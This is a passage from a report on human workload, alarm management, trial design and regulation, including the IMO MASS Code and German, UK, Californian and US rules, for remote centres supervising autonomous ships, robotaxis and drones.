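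In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) gave 23 participants up to four simultaneous requests from automated vehicles and compared three ways of guiding them. Participants preferred path planning and rated it the most usable, though they were less satisfied with it. They resolved the fewest requests when guiding the vehicle's trajectory. The number of requests resolved measures capacity more directly than any of the ratings.

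The most representative sample came from the German Aerospace Center (DLR). *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* describes a test with 34 people who had the professional background German law requires of technical supervisors for driverless vehicles. Schrank reports that they gained sufficient awareness of the situations and resolved them quickly, even with a second task. The results are encouraging for a well-designed workstation, but they do not show how the participants would perform in the seventh hour of a shift.

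### When measures disagree

Workload ratings and performance measures often lead to different conclusions about the same design. Musicant, Botzer and Richmond-Hacham (2024), in *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload in Simulated Teledriving of a Vehicle*, had 148 people drive a simulated car remotely. With a camera on the roof instead of at eye height, participants finished most tasks faster and reported less frustration and mental demand, but collision rates did not change.

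Such disagreements are informative because people can keep performance up for a while by trying harder. Their ratings then rise before their mistakes do.

| Workload rating | Performance | Likely explanation | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Good | Spare capacity, or nothing difficult happened | Add a harder event |
| High | Good | Extra effort is compensating | Test a longer shift |
| Low | Poor | Boredom, or problems the operator never noticed | Ask awareness questions |
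| High | Poor | Overload | Reduce machines or alerts |

A low rating with poor performance is the most dangerous result, since neither the operator nor a questionnaire will report a problem.

### Quiet watches

Operators can also fail when they have too little to do, and a centre designed only to prevent overload may cause such failures. In Arholm's study, participants supervising one ship tapped their fingers, whistled and took phone calls, while the other participants did not. Four participants said they could not do the job for more than an hour. Arholm did not formally measure boredom, and the one-ship group had only four people, too few to show how boredom affects reactions.

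Most of the other evidence is indirect. Arholm cites Mackworth's experiments, published in 1950, in which people watched a clock hand for occasional jumps and detected far fewer after about half an hour. He also describes a 2018 maritime study of 12 people by Pazouki and colleagues, in which all but one of the participants without special training failed to notice an automation failure that set off no alarm. Other experiments he cites found that people detect automation failures less often when the automation is more reliable, so making ships more reliable could make supervisors more likely to miss the faults that remain.

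Interviews with working mariners suggest the same. *Human Factors Challenges in Future Remote Operations for Electrified Short-Sea Ro-Ro Ferries* (Man and Persson, 2026) draws on visits to ships and remote centres and conversations with 44 maritime professionals. Many expected attention to lapse on repetitive crossings of 10 to 30 minutes, and some navigators expected their skills to fade as automation left them less to do. Man and Persson work for ABB, which makes equipment for ships, but these findings hardly favour its products. The interviews record what experienced people fear. They don't show how quickly attention or skill declines, and neither do the simulator trials, because none lasted a full watch.

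Giving a bored operator more ships fills the quiet hours but also makes the busy ones worse. Porathe instead suggests a schedule that mixes open-ocean watches over several ships with port entries and narrow passages, where the operator supervises fewer. Each period would have a "readiness level" indicating to the ship's automation how long the operator may need to respond. The automation would then request help earlier during a quiet watch.

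Centres can also give operators extra tasks. *Advancing maritime technology* cites a 2009 experiment in which people missed fewer signals when they received a second task after their attention had lapsed, and a 2011 driving study in which a spoken task helped most when drivers were least alert. The clicking in the engine-room study shows the risk, because it continued even when engineers were busy. An added task should therefore appear only in quiet periods and stop as soon as an alert arrives. Useful work, such as checking the next voyage plan, is easier to justify than an artificial game.

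Test alerts are artificial alarms that the centre sends to check whether operators respond. They give operators practice and provide a measurement that real alarms are too rare to provide. But if an operator gets one test per shift and one real critical alarm every 20 shifts, then 20 of every 21 critical alarms are tests, and operators may learn to treat them all as drills. Each test also takes time that the operator may need for a real alert.

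These problems are manageable if tests are less frequent, perhaps one a week, and the system cancels a test whenever a real alert arrives. Operators should know that tests occur but not when, and they should have to respond in full. During a test, the software must intercept their commands so that no real ship acts on them. For skills such as steering around a fishing fleet, a scheduled simulator session is safer and teaches more.

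### A trial that a reviewer could accept

A trial for a new centre has to show that the centre's operators can handle its machines, so the participants should be the people the company intends to employ, with the training it intends to give. *Rapid Mental Workload Detection of Air Traffic Controllers with Three EEG Sensors* attributes inaccurate data in earlier experiments to student controllers' lack of experience, and reports on 41 licensed controllers instead. Arholm cites a 1994 study in which pilots over-relied on automation more often than students did, so a trial with students could also make the results look too good.

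Each operator should work full shifts, including nights, and supervise different numbers of machines in random order. Comparing each operator's results across shifts removes much of the variation that obscured Arholm's results. Trials can use real ships with crews aboard, as Massterly's did, for realistic long shifts and a simulator for emergencies.

Emergencies in a trial have to be rare enough to surprise participants. In Arholm's trial, every session after the first had an incident, so participants could learn to expect one. *Remote Tower Air Traffic Controller Multimodal Fatigue Detection* describes an experiment in which the abnormal scenario appeared less often than the routine ones. A centre can go further by running some shifts with no event and others with two.

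The number of critical events in a trial limits how low a failure rate it can demonstrate. If operators handle all 13 events in a trial correctly, their true failure rate could still be as high as 21%, at the usual 95% confidence. Showing that they fail less than one time in ten takes 29 events with no failures, or 46 with one failure. Showing a rate below one in a hundred takes about 300 events with no failures.

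For example, 12 operators could each work four eight-hour shifts, with an average of one critical event per shift. That gives 48 events, and the trial can allow one failure. A team with a true failure rate of 2% would miss this standard in about a quarter of such trials, so the company needs to plan for a repeat under the same rules. Events handled by the same person are not fully independent, which is a reason to add operators rather than shifts.

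The company should write down its pass criteria before the first shift and give them to the reviewer. The figures in this table are invented.

| What the trial tests | Pass criterion |
|---|---|
| Critical alarms at unannounced times | Correct action within the allowable response time in at least 47 of 48 cases |
| Burst of alarms from one ship | Operator identifies the cause within ten minutes and misses no urgent alarm from another ship |
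| Lost connection to two ships at once | Both ships enter their fallback states, and the operator notices within one minute |
| Ordinary supervision | No command to the wrong ship and no ship left in manual control by mistake |
| Awareness questions | Operator correctly names each ship's mode and nearest hazard at least 90% of the time, in simulator shifts |
| Workload ratings | No fixed limit; a rise of 15 points over the operator's own rating with one ship leads to an interview |

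The trial should test a lost connection separately because it is an ordinary event. Man and Persson saw one during a visit to a remote centre. The trial should also include a busy operator handing the other ships to a colleague. At one centre they visited, a backup operator takes over the rest of the fleet whenever a critical event occupies the first operator, and participants doubted that this would work with more ships.

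If the company changes the alarms or displays after a failure, it has to rerun the affected tests. Otherwise it could adjust the design to the scenarios it happened to choose.

### Signs of overload in service

A trial covers a few weeks, but traffic, software and staff keep changing afterwards. The centre can watch for overload with data it already has, including its alarm logs and staff rota.

| Sign | How to count it | Other possible causes |
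|---|---|---|
| Missed alerts | Alerts without a correct action within the allowable response time | Fault cleared by itself; wrong time limit |
| Slower answers late in the shift | Median time to first correct action, for each hour of the shift | Harder traffic at that time of day |
| Instant acknowledgements | Acknowledged within two seconds, with no display opened | Familiar nuisance alarm |
| Silencing | Alarms silenced per shift, and for how long | Faulty sensor awaiting repair |
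| Overtime | Extra hours, skipped breaks and shifts covered by supervisors | Sickness or an unfilled post |

Answer times need the most careful comparison. If operators take 40 seconds to answer an alert in the second hour of a shift and 70 in the eighth, they may be tired, or the eighth hour may be when ships enter port. Comparing the same type of alert across shifts that start at different times separates the effect of fatigue from that of port arrivals. A sudden increase in two-second acknowledgements probably means that operators are clearing the screen without reading it.

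When operators work overtime, overload may not show in any other measure. A short-staffed centre may keep its ratio of ships to operators unchanged by making each person work longer, and its utilisation figures will look normal.

Weekly counts of late responses are small and vary by chance, so the centre should decide in advance what will trigger a review. Suppose a desk receives 50 high-priority alarms a week and operators normally respond too late to 2% of them, or one a week. Four or more late responses in a week would happen by chance only about once a year, which is rare enough to justify a review. A single late response should also trigger a review if the consequence could have been severe.

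If managers punish slow acknowledgements, operators will acknowledge alerts faster without understanding them any sooner, and supervision will get worse even though the logged times improve. Managers do better to ask the operator what else was happening at the time, and then to remove alerts, move a ship to another desk or add a person to the shift.

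## What laws and codes require of alerts and staffing

A company with good trial results still has to satisfy the authority that approves its ships or vehicles. Few rules set a limit on alerts or on machines per operator, so most companies have to propose and defend their own limits.

### Ships that come under the new code

The main text for ships is IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), adopted in May as resolution MSC.595(111). It has been in effect since 1 July 2026 but is not mandatory for shipping companies unless the flag state, the country where the ship is registered, makes it a condition of approval.

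The Code covers cargo ships under chapter I of SOLAS, the main convention on ship safety, and the remote operations centres that run them. It applies where the flag state considers other rules impracticable or insufficient. It can also cover a ship with a crew, for example if someone ashore runs the engine room. SOLAS mainly covers international voyages, so the three ships in Massterly's trial, which work in Norwegian waters, probably fall outside the Code unless Norway chooses to apply it.

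### What the Code expects of alerts

Chapter 13 calls for an "alert management optimization" based on the ship's concept of operations, a document that describes what the ship does, its operating limits and the people involved. Operators should be able to notice and evaluate alerts and judge which is most urgent. The system should be able to minimise the number of alerts, especially high-priority ones. The IMO gives no maximum rate and no definition of an alarm flood, so a centre could claim to have minimised alarms whether it had six an hour or sixty. A designer can propose the process-industry limits, adjusted for measured handling times, and ask the flag state to accept them as a criterion.

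Most of the chapter's principles come from the IMO's standard for bridge alert management, but some are new and concern fleets. A workstation that shows alerts from several ships should group them by ship, and its operator should be able to pass any one ship's alerts to another workstation. Only the operator in charge of a task should be able to acknowledge or silence its alerts, though colleagues may see them.

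The Code also lists examples of alerts that a conventional ship would not need:

- the ship enters a fallback state, or recognises that it has to
- the ship has left the conditions it can operate in safely, but cannot enter a fallback state
- a failure affects an autonomous or remote function or removes a backup
- a critical system exceeds its design limits, or is about to
- the centre itself loses power, communications, software or a workstation.

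The Code classifies any abnormal situation that concerns more than one ship as an alarm, which could add needless alarms. An alarm makes sense when a satellite failure sends six ships into their fallback states, but a brief dropout that every ship handles by switching links belongs in the log. The alarm philosophy should therefore define "abnormal" to exclude interruptions the ships handle by themselves.

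The master, who stays responsible for the ship even from ashore, should receive its alerts at all times. The Code allows each ship only one master at a time but doesn't limit how many ships one master may have. A master of six ships should receive the alerts from all six, whoever handles them. In an emergency, the master and other dedicated operators should be able to control the affected ship until the emergency is over. Someone else then has to take command of the other five, and the Code calls for giving a new master enough time to understand each ship first. A centre that relies on one master for a fleet therefore needs a second master who already knows the ships.

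### Time limits without numbers

Several of the Code's requirements concern time, but none sets a limit in seconds or minutes. Operators should have "ample time" to understand a situation and take control, and should be able to override the navigation system immediately. If nobody acknowledges a fire alarm, a second alarm should sound at the control station and throughout the ship, but the Code does not specify after how long.

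Operators responsible for a ship should also "always be able and prepared" to take over its autonomous functions. Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with one person supervising several ships. In the earlier example of six ships, alarms occupy the operator half the time, so about half of new alarms arrive while the operator is busy with another ship. The company can satisfy the provision only by showing that each ship stays safe while it waits, or that a second person is free. The timing test described earlier is a practical way to show this.

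### How many people a centre needs

Each ship needs a minimum safe manning document from its flag state, and a centre needs one for every ship it operates. A centre with several ships also needs a master plan for watchkeeping and other tasks, which every flag state that issued one of those documents must approve. The strictest flag state will in effect set the ratio of ships to operators, unless the company moves that state's ships to another operator.

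There should be enough staff for normal operation, fallback states and emergencies, without causing fatigue. For rest hours, the Code refers to the international convention on seafarers' training and watchkeeping, which requires at least ten hours of rest in any 24 and 77 in any week. Under the Code, companies should also design watches that keep operators attentive, so the approval also covers whether workload is too low.

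Adding a ship can reopen the approval. For example, under the Code, if operators are approved for one ship and their centre then takes on a second, the flag state may need to review its assumptions. This is probably the most useful staffing provision, because the second ship changes the work more than its own certificate would show. But if a flag state withdraws a centre's certificate for one ship, under the Code it should review the effect only on the centre's other certificates that it issued itself. Another country's ship could therefore stay with the same overloaded operators until somebody told that country.

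### Evidence for approval

The company builds its case for approval from several documents.

| Document | What it should contain about operators |
|---|---|
| Concept of operations | People's roles aboard and ashore, minimum staffing and operating limits |
| Risk assessment | Hazards and safeguards, including events that affect several systems at once |
| Task allocation summary | Division of work between people and machines in normal, abnormal and emergency conditions |
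| Verification and validation plan | Tests of high-risk functions, faults, unexpected inputs and fallback states |
| Master plan for the centre | Watchkeeping and other tasks across all its ships |

Under the Code, the task allocation summary should make it possible to evaluate operators' expected workload. This gives designers a reason to submit their load calculation, assumed handling times and trial results. But the Code has no method for measuring workload and no pass mark, so two flag states could reach opposite conclusions from the same results.

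Operators should help validate the system in realistic scenarios before it is certified. Simulation can supplement full-scale tests but should not replace them. A provisional certificate lets a centre start work for a limited period in a limited area while it completes its tests. That period suits a trial over full watches. The final certificate lists the centre's operational limits, and a flag state could include a maximum number of ships for each kind of water.

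Under the Code, systems should keep their logs for at least 30 days and supply them to the flag state on request. IEC recommends the same minimum period for alarm analysis, but 30 days of records can easily miss a rare burst of alarms. A centre that wants to show what happens in winter storms as well as in calm weather should keep at least a year of alarm records.

### The road to a mandatory code

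The IMO intends to replace the Code with a mandatory one after an "experience-building phase", in which governments and companies report how the current text works. According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026), the working group ran out of time to draft a framework for this phase. The Committee is due to consider the framework, a reporting template and a data repository at its next session, in December 2026.

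According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026), work on the mandatory code is planned for 2028, adoption for no later than 1 July 2030 and entry into force for 1 January 2032. Several delegations called these dates unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026) notes that the IMO can adopt the code before the experience-building phase is complete, so evidence from that phase may also arrive too late to inform it.

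If the December template includes alarms per operator per hour, the largest number of alarms in ten minutes, handling times and ships per operator, the IMO could base a future limit on measurements from ships. If it covers only whether companies found chapter 13 workable, the mandatory code will probably be as vague about numbers as the present one. Some delegations want standardised data but don't want reporting to be too burdensome. These four measures would add little work because a well-run centre needs them anyway.

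### A separate standard for engine-room alarms

The IMO is also writing a performance standard for alerts in engine control rooms. DNV, a ship classification society, says the standard is meant to reduce the risk that alarms overwhelm engineers in critical situations, as they did on the Viking Sky. The road map sets a completion date of 2028.

At a meeting in January 2026, the Institute of Marine Engineering, Science and Technology (IMarEST, 2026) objected to modelling this standard on the one for the bridge. It told the IMO that the bridge standard was designed for a place where somebody is always on watch. Engine rooms are staffed intermittently, and one fault can spread through several machines, so alarms there help engineers diagnose faults as well as alerting them. The institute identified poor rationalisation, nuisance alarms, alarms that stay on, alarm floods and weak suppression rules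 as problems. It recommended the life-cycle approach of IEC 62682, in which a company keeps measuring and improving its alarm system after installing it.

The sub-committee agreed to develop a separate instrument instead of changing the bridge standard. This meets the engineers' main objection, though it does not commit the IMO to following IEC 62682. The evidence from ships supports the engineers. On the cruise ship described earlier, a bridge-style display would make the wrongly mounted valves easier to notice, but their alarms would still sound thousands of times.

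The decision creates a conflict for remote centres. Under the MASS Code, both machinery and navigation alerts should follow the basic principles of the bridge standard. From about 2028, an engineer aboard may work under one standard while a colleague ashore receives the same alarms under another. Remote centres could sensibly use common priorities, sounds and acknowledgement rules on the shared desk, and follow the engine-room approach when deciding which alarms exist and when to suppress them.

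### Alarms that classification rules require

Some alarms are compulsory, so reviewers cannot delete them even if they fail the reviewers' tests. SOLAS requires ships with periodically unattended engine rooms to have an alarm system that calls the engineers if nobody attends to an alarm locally "within a limited time", but it does not specify the time limit. The system must be able to show more than one fault at once, and accepting one alarm must not block another.

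Classification societies, which inspect ships against technical rules, also require specific alarms. UR M35 is the International Association of Classification Societies' common list for main engines in unattended engine rooms. It specifies which readings, such as low lubricating-oil pressure, must raise an alarm and which must also start a standby pump, slow the engine or stop it. Such lists set a minimum set of alarms but don't limit the total number.

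Class lists of required alarms were written for engineers who could reach the engine room. In the earlier oil-pressure example, a remote operator had no time to prevent the damage, so the review replaced the alarm with an automatic action. If the class list still requires an alarm, the designer can record it aboard and send the operator one message about the lost standby pump, provided the classification society accepts this as equivalent. It is best to ask the society before the review, because a rejection could put hundreds of alarms back on the operator's screen.

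### Rules for road vehicles and drones

Lawmakers have mostly regulated driverless vehicles by making somebody responsible for responding. The table gives the main provisions that affect a remote operator.

| Rule and status | Whom it binds | Alerts and response times | Machines per operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany: Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021; in force | Manufacturers, vehicle owners and technical supervisors | Vehicle must signal early enough that it needs a decision; supervisor must act without delay | No fixed number |
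| United Kingdom: Automated Vehicles Act 2024; government plans full implementation in the second half of 2027 | Licensed operators of journeys with no responsible driver aboard | Operator must detect and respond to problems; regulations supply the details | No number in the Act |
| California: Assembly Bill 1777 of 2024; duties from 1 July 2026 | Manufacturers of driverless vehicles | Voice link between emergency responders and a remote operator; two minutes to direct vehicles away from an area that officials close | No fixed number |
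| United States: part 107 drone rules; in force | Pilots of small drones | Drone normally stays within the pilot's sight | One, unless the regulator grants a waiver |
| United States: part 108, as proposed in August 2025 | Companies flying drones beyond visual line of sight | Company-level responsibility for supervising flights | Fleet caps for some permits, such as 100 delivery drones |

The German law comes closest to the timing test. A vehicle must alert its technical supervisor that a decision is needed while enough time remains to make it, so the manufacturer has to know how long a decision takes. The supervisor must respond "without delay", which in German law generally means without culpable delay, so a supervisor who is busy with another vehicle may not be at fault for answering late. A regulator would do better to target the company that assigned too many vehicles to that person.

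California's two-minute limit is easier to check, but it applies to instructions from officials, not to requests from vehicles. Draft regulations published by the state's Department of Motor Vehicles in April 2025 would also require companies to answer emergency responders' calls within 30 seconds. Such a limit would have been relevant to San Francisco's dispatchers during the power cut of December 2025, but it would not have shortened a car's wait at a dark junction. A company could also meet it by moving staff from vehicle requests to phone calls.

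The United Nations forum for vehicle regulations has been working on a regulation for automated driving systems. The draft relies on a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, tests, and monitoring in service. Even after adoption, the regulation would affect a company only in countries that apply it.

When Senator Markey wrote to seven companies in February 2026, federal vehicle standards did not limit how many vehicles a remote operator could handle or how long the operator could take to answer them. He has promised a bill. When he asked, none of the companies disclosed how often its vehicles call for help. A regulator that needs those figures therefore has to require them as a condition of the permit, and can keep them confidential if publishing them would harm competition.

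The drone proposal limits the size of some fleets, which is different from limiting the number of drones per person. A fleet cap doesn't help an operator who has too many aircraft on an ordinary day, but it does limit how many can need help after one software fault, the situation where staffing ratios work worst. Companies should check the final text before relying on the proposed figures.

### Fixed ratios, time limits or a safety case

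A fixed ratio of operators to vehicles has the advantage that an inspector can check it by counting people and machines. It needs no alert data, and a company under financial pressure cannot argue for a looser limit. One drone per pilot is reasonable when flying takes the pilot's full attention. But when an operator supervises ships, bad weather can double the workload without changing the ratio. A fixed ratio also gives a company no reason to remove needless alarms, because doing so would not allow it to assign more ships to each operator.

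A duty to respond within a set time regulates something closer to what matters, and it lets a company with better machines employ fewer people. Its weakness is that late answers come in bursts, so a regulator who received only monthly averages would hardly notice that the service had failed. If the law required the robotaxi centre described earlier, with 14 operators and 600 requests an hour, to answer within 30 seconds, about 2.4% of requests would miss the limit on an ordinary day. If requests tripled for half an hour, new ones would start to miss it less than half a minute into the surge, and nearly all would miss it for the next two and a half hours. The surge would raise the late share for a month of round-the-clock service only to about 2.8%.

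Time limits also reward fast answers, whether or not they are right. The agent in Austin who answered "No" about the school bus could have met any plausible limit. A company could also improve its figures by making its cars request help less often. The regulator therefore has to check a sample of answers and a sample of situations in which the car did not request help.

The MASS Code and the UN draft both leave the number to a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Only this approach suits both a robotaxi agent who answers short questions and an engineer whose ship alarms take much longer to handle. The company knows its machines better than a regulator does and can justify different numbers for open water, harbour approaches and bad weather.

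The regulator then depends on the company's assumptions, and small errors in them can have large effects. Suppose the safety case for the six ships assumes that an alarm takes 20 minutes to handle, but in service it takes 30. Utilisation rises from 50% to 75%, and the average wait rises from 20 minutes to 90. The ratio is still the approved one, and nobody reading the safety case could find the mistake, or tell whether the company had chosen easy scenarios for its trial or a software update had since changed the alarms.

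For most fleets, a safety case with published or confidential reporting is the best basis, as long as the permit turns the safety case's assumptions into limits. A permit could allow a desk to supervise six ships in open water and two during port approaches, provided average handling time stays below 20 minutes and no urgent alarm waits longer than its allowable response time. The company would report its worst ten minutes and longest waits as well as monthly averages, and would have to remove one ship from the desk if it exceeded the limits. The regulator could check the reports against raw logs and, once or twice a year, send the centre an unannounced burst of simulated alerts.
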